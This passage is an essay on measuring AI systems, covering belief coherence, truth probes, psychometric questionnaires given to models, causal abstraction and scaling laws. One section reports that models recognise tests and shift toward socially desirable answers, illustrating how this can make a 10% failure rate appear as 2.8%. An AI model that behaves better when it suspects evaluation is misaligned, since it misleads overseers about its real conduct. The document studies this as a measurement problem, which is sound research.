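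Fair coin tosses can provide a scale for measuring degrees of belief. Three tosses have eight equally likely results. If someone thinks rain is more likely than getting any one of five chosen results, but less likely than getting any one of six, their degree of belief in rain is between 0.625 and 0.75. Ten tosses would narrow that range to less than a thousandth.

A person whose betting prices violate the probability axioms will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%, and buys bets at those prices. They pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't, so they spend $1.10 to get back $1. Someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is open to a money pump. If they pay a cent each time they trade for an option they prefer,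 after three trades they have what they started with and are three cents poorer.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers can exploit language models in both ways, and proposes using violations of the axioms as a training signal. This training would need no answer key, but it would only make the model consistent, and a consistent model can still have terrible beliefs and goals.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested coherence in 2024 with identities such as

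P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

The language models' probabilities often violated these identities, in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Chawla and colleagues' factual questions provide an example of an incoherent belief. Among the rankings that best described DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, the one with the most weight placed Denver 41st out of 50 American cities by population, and two others placed it third. Denver is 19th, so a single score somewhere in the middle might look like a reasonable estimate while describing none of the model's rankings.

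Researchers also have to decide which number is the model's degree of belief. A model can write "80%", assign a probability of 80% to the token "yes", or pay up to 80 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the answer is yes, and these numbers may differ. The token probability changes with the temperature setting (doubling the temperature turns 80% into 67% when "yes" and "no" are the only options), but degrees of belief are supposed to have a fixed scale, with no unit for researchers to choose.

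### Beliefs in the activations

A researcher might hope to avoid this choice by reading beliefs from a model's activations. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They gave it pairs of a statement and its negation and trained it to make

p(statement) + p(negation) = 1,

while keeping one of the two close to 0. This uses a law of probability as the definition of a belief, but it doesn't determine the answer. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.1 to its negation, a second probe that swaps the two numbers satisfies the equation equally well. So would a probe for what most people think, since that also reverses when someone negates the statement.

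The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this method in 2023, along with a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. Both failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on the same kinds of statements with a "not" in them. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief:

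- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability across related statements.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on it.

Later work solved part of the problem with negation. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that true and false statements differ along two directions in a model's activations, one of which reverses when the statement is negative. Probes trained only on positive statements mix the two directions and generalise much worse than probes trained on both positive and negative statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had also shown that moving activations along a truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true, which is evidence that the model uses that direction. But in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, most of the features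 that best matched a truth probe were not among those that most affected the model's answers.

Progress on coherence has been slower. A probe's output of 0.7 looks like a degree of belief, but the number also depends on the probe's training. For the outputs to count as degrees of belief, those for "Canberra is Australia's capital", "Sydney is Australia's capital" and the same statement about each other candidate would have to add up to about 1. Checking many such sets would test whether the probe measures an amount of confidence or only sorts statements into likely and unlikely.

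### Questionnaires for a new kind of respondent

There is no comparable theorem for personality traits. Psychologists support their questionnaires with decades of data on people, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. The scores can be compared between people and models only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that a person and a model with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers.

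*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives several reasons to doubt that a language model's preferences, beliefs and traits meet the conditions for measurement. Human anxiety involves a body, a lasting self and threats to both, so it is unclear what a model's agreement with "I worry about the future" would indicate. Items from popular questionnaires also appear in training data, so a model may repeat familiar patterns of answers. Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Lin compares a stable score to the reading of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stays at the top of its scale and gives almost no information about the water.

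Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured the habit of agreeing with everything. Good questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I keep my cool" on a scale of neuroticism. On a scale from 1 to 5, if F is the average answer to ordinary items and R the average answer to reversed ones, then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2,

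bias = (F + R)/2 − 3.

| | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neurotic person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A questionnaire with no reversed items could give the same score to a respondent who has a trait and one who is biased towards agreeing with any statement. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared them with about 21,000 people. Among people, agreement with the regular neuroticism items and agreement with the reversed ones had a correlation of −0.82, as expected if people differ mainly in the trait. Among models, the correlation was +0.68. Across five traits, this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

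This bias also makes bad questionnaires look reliable. Psychologists check whether answers to a questionnaire's items are consistent, and a model that agrees with everything looks consistent if no items are reversed. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, models looked less consistent as the share of reversed items rose (correlation −0.95). The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones, but still larger than in the average person.

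Meyer and colleagues' percentages describe differences between models. They would also be high if every model had the same strong trait, since a trait that doesn't vary can't explain differences. Most models' trait estimates were close to the middle of the scale, so this didn't happen here, but it could happen with a questionnaire about helpfulness.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the scores. Models high on this dimension tended to agree more with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner life, and less with statements that make a person look good. A tendency to agree with everything can't fully explain this dimension, because models high on it were less likely to agree with some items, including ones about loneliness.

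When the researchers told models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about many of these items. This fits the idea that models differ in how readily they claim experiences as their own, perhaps because of how companies train them to describe themselves. That idea is only part of the explanation, since ratings of the items' content, including inner life and social desirability, explained just 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the dimension. Still, two models' empathy or mindfulness scores may differ largely because the models talk about themselves differently.

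### Scores as descriptions of behaviour

The best defence of these scores is that they can predict behaviour, whether or not they measure inner traits. A company choosing a chatbot for customer service wants to know whether its replies will be patient. A score that predicts this is useful to the company even without a theory of patience in machines.

*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama models a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations. Answers to related items agreed, different concepts stayed distinguishable, and the scores predicted stated intentions to buy, much as with people. Only LLaMA-2 failed one of the criteria. But none of the items was reversed, and each model saw its earlier answers, the first of which the researchers had picked at random. Some of the agreement may therefore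 come from the models keeping their later answers consistent with that first one.

The defence also needs evidence about behaviour outside the questionnaire, but "I intend to buy" is itself a questionnaire item. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' reports of their traits correlated only weakly with their behaviour. A company that wants a patient chatbot would do better to give it a thousand conversations with angry customers and count the rude replies. That count is on an absolute scale and doesn't require a theory of personality, although it describes only those conversations.

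### When a model recognises a test

Counting a chatbot's rude replies in tests shows how rude it is in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

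Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect can distort personality scores. The more questions they put in one prompt, the easier it was to tell that the prompt was a personality test, and the more the answers moved towards socially desirable traits. GPT-4's scores shifted by about 1.2 human standard deviations. Meyer and colleagues avoided some of this distortion by asking each question in a fresh conversation.

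Even a trivial question can look like a test to a language model. When Tak and colleagues asked a small Qwen model whether it preferred $20 or $30, its written reasoning described the question as "probably testing" whether it knew it couldn't make such a choice. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered $30. The answer may have reflected a guess about what the researchers wanted to hear, rather than the preference about money they meant to measure.

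A voltmeter that draws too much current also changes what it measures, but an engineer can calculate the correction. The same calculation for a language model needs numbers that are hard to get. Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see good behaviour in 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2% of cases and report a failure rate of 2.8%, when the rate in ordinary use is 10%.

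Testers would have to know which tests the model recognised to correct the figure. Asking the model is unreliable, because the question reveals the test. They could read its activations, but Šekrst and Geld object that a signal for "this is a test" may only be a signal for artificial wording. Testers could instead use records of real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test, but they can't safely do that for the dangerous situations they most need to test.

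## Can one theory connect hardware, internal states and behaviour?

Researchers study each level of an AI system with different methods. Perrier expects this to continue, but also wants overarching principles for combining measurements from different levels. Perrier doesn't state those principles, and their content would depend on what "one theory" means.

A common formal language would be the easiest thing to get. Perrier's four-part declaration already provides one, because researchers can use it to state claims about volts, activations or preferences. But stating claims in the same language doesn't connect a claim about activations to a claim about behaviour.

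No single set of axioms can cover every level. The voltages of batteries in series add up much as the lengths of rods do, but the rounded addition inside a chip isn't associative, and the axioms for preferences are about lotteries. Physics has no such set either, since temperatures don't combine the way lengths do. Rizza thinks it is counterproductive to treat measurement theory as a uniform foundation for all the sciences, because sciences use different parts of it for different purposes.

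The most ambitious theory would contain laws that link quantities at different levels, as physicists link the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules. In AI, such a law might relate the strength of a signal in a model's activations to its success rate on some task. Measurement theory can't supply the law, but it can limit its form. Suppose x and y are both on ratio scales, and changing the unit of x has no effect except to change the unit of y. Luce showed in 1959 that the law must then be

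y = r xˢ

for some constants r and s. The area of a square is an example, because doubling the side always multiplies the area by four, in inches or centimetres. Rizza notes that not every law meets Luce's condition. In radioactive decay, the remaining mass is q = a e⁻ᵇᵗ, and no change in the unit of mass can make up for switching from hours to minutes. The constant b has to change instead. Anyone who proposes a law between levels of an AI system should therefore check which constants depend on the units.

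### How temperature got its scale

Optimists about measuring minds often cite temperature, which people could also only rank at first. Larroulet Philippi describes how temperature faced an early version of the quantity objection. Medieval followers of Aristotle held that each degree of heat was a different quality, since putting two hot bodies together doesn't make a greater heat.

The first temperature instruments, called thermoscopes, showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. Fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, added a zero and a unit, but they didn't establish whether the degrees in between were equal. Suppose two thermometers contain different fluids. Each is marked 0 in ice water and 100 in boiling water, with 100 equal divisions between the marks. In a tub of warm water, one reads 50 and the other 44, so at least one fluid must expand unevenly.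 To find out which, the experimenter would have to compare each fluid's volume with its temperature, which requires a thermometer whose degrees are already known to be equal.

Philosophers call this circle the problem of coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to it. Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people chose one as the standard. Hasok Chang, who wrote a history of thermometry in 2004, argues that the choice was neither arbitrary nor final. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold and built instruments that corrected it. Better readings led to better theories, which people then used to improve the instruments. Chang calls each round of correction an "epistemic iteration". On this account, the growing agreement between theory and instruments justifies the scale, so it doesn't need a starting point free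 of assumptions.

Within a single experiment, a second instrument can remove the circularity. A mercury thermometer relies on thermal expansion, so using it alone to test whether objects expand when heated would assume the law being tested. The experimenter can first check it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't depend on that law.

The same circle appears in AI when researchers infer ability from scores by assuming a logistic curve. To check the curve, they would need to measure ability in some other way. Fixed points are easy to find, because the weights of a published model don't change and anyone can run it as a reference. Two reference models would give a zero and a unit, but the spacing of values between them would still depend on the curve. AI has no equivalent of the gas thermometer. A signal in a model's activations could serve as one, but only if researchers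 could read ability from it without first fitting it to benchmark scores.

Sometimes scientists also correct measurements to fit a theory. Thomas Kuhn's example is John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming it was true. A test designer who drops questions that don't fit the Rasch model seems to do the same. The correction is legitimate if the improved instrument then agrees with results that nobody used to improve it. Michell also warns that success in measuring temperature doesn't mean every attribute that comes in degrees will turn out to be quantitative.

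### Maps that preserve interventions

The most developed proposal for linking levels in AI is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple account of a system is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. Just as the representational theory preserves observed relations among rods, causal abstraction preserves the effects of interventions when it maps the states of a network to those of a simpler account:

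τ(result of intervention I in the network) = result of intervention ω(I) in the simple account.

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. A researcher can change the network, run it and translate the resulting state with τ, or translate the change with ω and run the simple model. Both procedures must give the same result.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three units:

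Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The output is half the sum of the units' values. For the inputs 7 and 4, the units compute 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues simplify this to an account in which the middle step records only which number is larger, and the last step copies that number. This account gives the right output for every pair of inputs.

An interchange intervention, which moves values from one run of the network into another, can test whether the account also describes how the network works. For the inputs 2 and 6, Y₁ is 0 and Y₂ is 4. If we run the network on 7 and 4 again but replace Y₁ and Y₂ with these values, the middle step in the simple account records that the second number is larger, so the output should be 4. The network's output is (0 + 4 + 11)/2 = 7.5. The account is therefore not an exact abstraction by Geiger and colleagues'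 own definition, although they present it as one.

A different account passes the test. In this account, the middle step records the difference d between the two numbers, and the output is half of x₁ + x₂ + d. The intervention sets d to 4, so the output is (11 + 4)/2 = 7.5, as in the network. The network adds half the difference between the numbers to their average and never chooses between them.

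This matters for measurement because d is a quantity. Raising d by 2 always raises the output by 1, so interventions give its amounts a meaning, as laying rods end to end does for length. The variable "which number is larger" has only two values, so it could at most be a classification. Causal abstraction can therefore provide evidence about whether an internal state comes in amounts, which neither a probe's accuracy nor a benchmark score can do alone.

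Exact maps can also be chained. A map from bits in memory to a program and a map from that program to a simpler algorithm together give a map from the bits to the algorithm. A theory connecting hardware with behaviour would need this property. But for trained networks, the maps are usually approximate. Researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the simpler algorithm predicts. If each of two maps holds for 95% of interventions, the chain may hold for only 90%. The percentage also depends on which interventions researchers try and how often they try each.

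### Maps that fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction is trivial if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
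- At every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because activations that differ for every input identify the input. A flexible map can use them to look up the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate step, and choose new activations that make the rest of the network produce the required output. The map is then running the algorithm, and the network may be doing something else. In measurement theory's terms, a map that can be any one-to-one function treats the activations as nominal labels, so their order, distance and direction no longer restrict which account fits.

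Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps and tested them on held-out examples. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Of the four model sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. With a flexible map, however, the algorithm fitted all four perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. The fit for the two smallest models was worse after training.

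The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage. A linear map came close only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Linear maps thus seem to track something the model learns. But Sutter and colleagues don't consider them a complete solution, because there is strong evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Linear maps may miss that information, but a researcher who allows any map will find whatever they look for.

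Philosophers have raised a similar worry about computers in general. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite program. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and someone could pair the first with "read 2 and 3", the second with "add" and the third with "write 5". The usual reply is that this pairing covers only what actually happened. A calculator would have shown 9 if someone had entered 4 and 5, but nothing in the stone corresponds to entering other numbers.

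That reply is not enough to defend unrestricted causal abstraction, because Sutter and colleagues' maps also cover other inputs and interventions that give part of the network a value it would have had on another input. The restriction has to apply to the map itself. Engineers restrict the map for hardware by fixing which voltages count as 0 and which as 1 before the chip runs any program. Nobody has an equivalent rule for the activations of a trained network, so researchers have to find the map and justify it at the same time.

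One possible restriction is that the map must work on examples that weren't used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues' theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But the maps they trained on the random language models passed a held-out test, so this requirement is too weak on its own. A map that passes such a test may also still fail on other inputs. A discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that, given a model that an account fits on inputs 1 to n, one can define another model that behaves identically on those inputs but breaks the account on input n + 1.

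A better restriction comes from the philosophy of mind. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. The second criterion excludes the random language models because they can't perform the task.

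Misrepresentation matters for models that do perform their task. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This hypothesis predicts that changing the activations to represent a noun would make the model accept the sentence. Sutter and colleagues fitted their maps to the answers of an algorithm that makes no mistakes, so there is no reason to expect those maps to predict a model's errors. A convincing map would be simple, fail on an untrained network, and explain some of the trained network's errors.

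### From training resources to skills

Scaling laws link levels in a different way. They relate the size of a model and the amount of its training data to how well it performs, without describing what happens inside it. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, add latent skills between the resources and the scores. For a model with s parameters trained on t tokens,

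skill = family term + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t),

expected score = γ + (1 − γ) σ(λ · skills + b).

A family is a group of related models, γ is the score from guessing, σ is the logistic function, and λ is how much a benchmark depends on each skill.

Cai and colleagues fitted this to 285 models and 12 benchmarks and settled on four skills. They predicted the scores of models they had left out, using data that included smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals. The intervals were wide for two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, where scores don't rise consistently with size.

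These predictions are a success, but the skills are defined partly by convention. As with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's two factors, any invertible linear transformation of the skills would fit the data equally well, so Cai and colleagues chose four benchmarks as anchors and assumed that each measures only one skill. The mathematical skill is therefore defined as what the MATH benchmark measures, and its unit is the standard deviation of the family terms.

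Even a comparison between skills can depend on the units. Cai and colleagues conclude that instruction following depends less on training data than mathematics does, because its coefficient for data is 0.32 and that of mathematics is 0.77. But the formula also contains the product of log s and log t, so these coefficients give the effect of data only where log s is zero, which means a model with one billion parameters if s is in billions. At 70 billion, the effects would be 0.88 for mathematics and 0.98 for instruction following, so the conclusion doesn't hold without a stated model size.

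The law can also help a developer divide a computing budget between model size and training data. For about 4 × 10²¹ operations, the best split it gives is 70 million parameters and 9.5 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 4.45 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common-sense reasoning. Both splits lie at the edge of the range that Cai and colleagues allowed, so they are a better guide to which way to shift the budget than to the exact numbers.

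These equations don't include activations. Two models with the same size, data and family term have the same predicted skills, even if they solve problems in different ways. The family term also absorbs everything that size and data leave out, and nobody can estimate it well for a new family without testing one of its models. Like a table of how hot a pot gets over time on each stove, the equations are useful for prediction but don't explain the underlying process.

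### What the measured states would be

A researcher might measure a model's reasoning with a written test and with a probe on its activations. Whether both measure the same thing depends on what a measured quantity is.

Operationalists define a quantity by the procedure for measuring it, so for them the test and the probe measure two different quantities. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that even length is strictly one concept when measured with rulers and another when measured by timing electromagnetic pulses. He allowed the two to share a name as long as their results agreed within experimental error. Operationalism suits a statement like "the model got 80% on this test", which can be true whether or not the model has some hidden ability. But it can't explain why anyone should try to improve a test of reasoning, since a changed test would measure a different quantity.

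A realist holds that the quantity exists whether or not anyone measures it. On this view, instruments can be more or less accurate, and two of them may agree because they respond to the same quantity. Of the three views, only realism implies that a probe and a test could straightforwardly measure the same property at different levels. The difference d in the small network is a good candidate for such a property, since interventions reveal it.

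Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that consistent and predictive results, the standard in Perrier's "methodological realism", are not enough to call an attribute real. Their maps perfectly predicted the effects of held-out interventions on random networks that lacked the ability the maps were meant to reveal. Perrier's hypothesis would need a further condition, such as that the measurement fails on a network without the ability.

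On model-based accounts, measuring means assigning a value to a parameter in a model of the measuring process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assignment has to fit background theory, and results have to be consistent across instruments, environments and models. Unlike the representational theory, these accounts don't require anyone to observe relations among the objects beforehand. Cai and colleagues take a similar view of their family term, which they describe as a tool for capturing differences between families.

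The model-based view seems the most useful for AI at present, because researchers can use a number before they know whether it refers to something real. But its requirements are demanding, and most measures of AI capability have a statistical model but little background theory and no independent instrument. Researchers also don't have to choose one view for the whole machine. They can reasonably be realists about voltages and operationalists about benchmark scores.

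### A library of theorems

Measurement theory could also be extended to AI in a more modest way. In 2015, the philosopher Conrad Heilmann proposed treating the representational theory as a "library of theorems" that scientists can use when they form concepts. According to Rizza, Heilmann sees two main ways to use it. Researchers can look up the conditions an attribute must meet to be measured on a certain kind of scale, and develop a concept with those conditions in mind. They can also start with numbers that people already use and work out what structure their use presupposes.

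The second use suits AI, where researchers usually have numbers before they know what would make them meaningful. A researcher could take the differences on a capability index and ask what would have to be true of models and tasks for those differences to be meaningful. The theorems of conjoint measurement give one set of conditions, including independence and double cancellation. The researcher can ask this without first proving that capability is a quantity, but using a theorem is not evidence that its conditions hold.

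Rizza objects that Heilmann separates the theorems from the experiments that gave rise to them. Measurement theorists developed much of their mathematics for actual data, and some of it doesn't use the standard kind of map from objects to numbers. Rizza also distinguishes showing that an attribute has the right structure from showing that a particular set of data fits it. Even if the data meet the conditions that researchers can test, and the process behind them satisfies the rest, there may be no suitable numbers for those data, so researchers have to check directly whether a set of inequalities has a solution. For a table of AI models and tasks, a computer can do this almost instantly once the ranking of the success rates is known.
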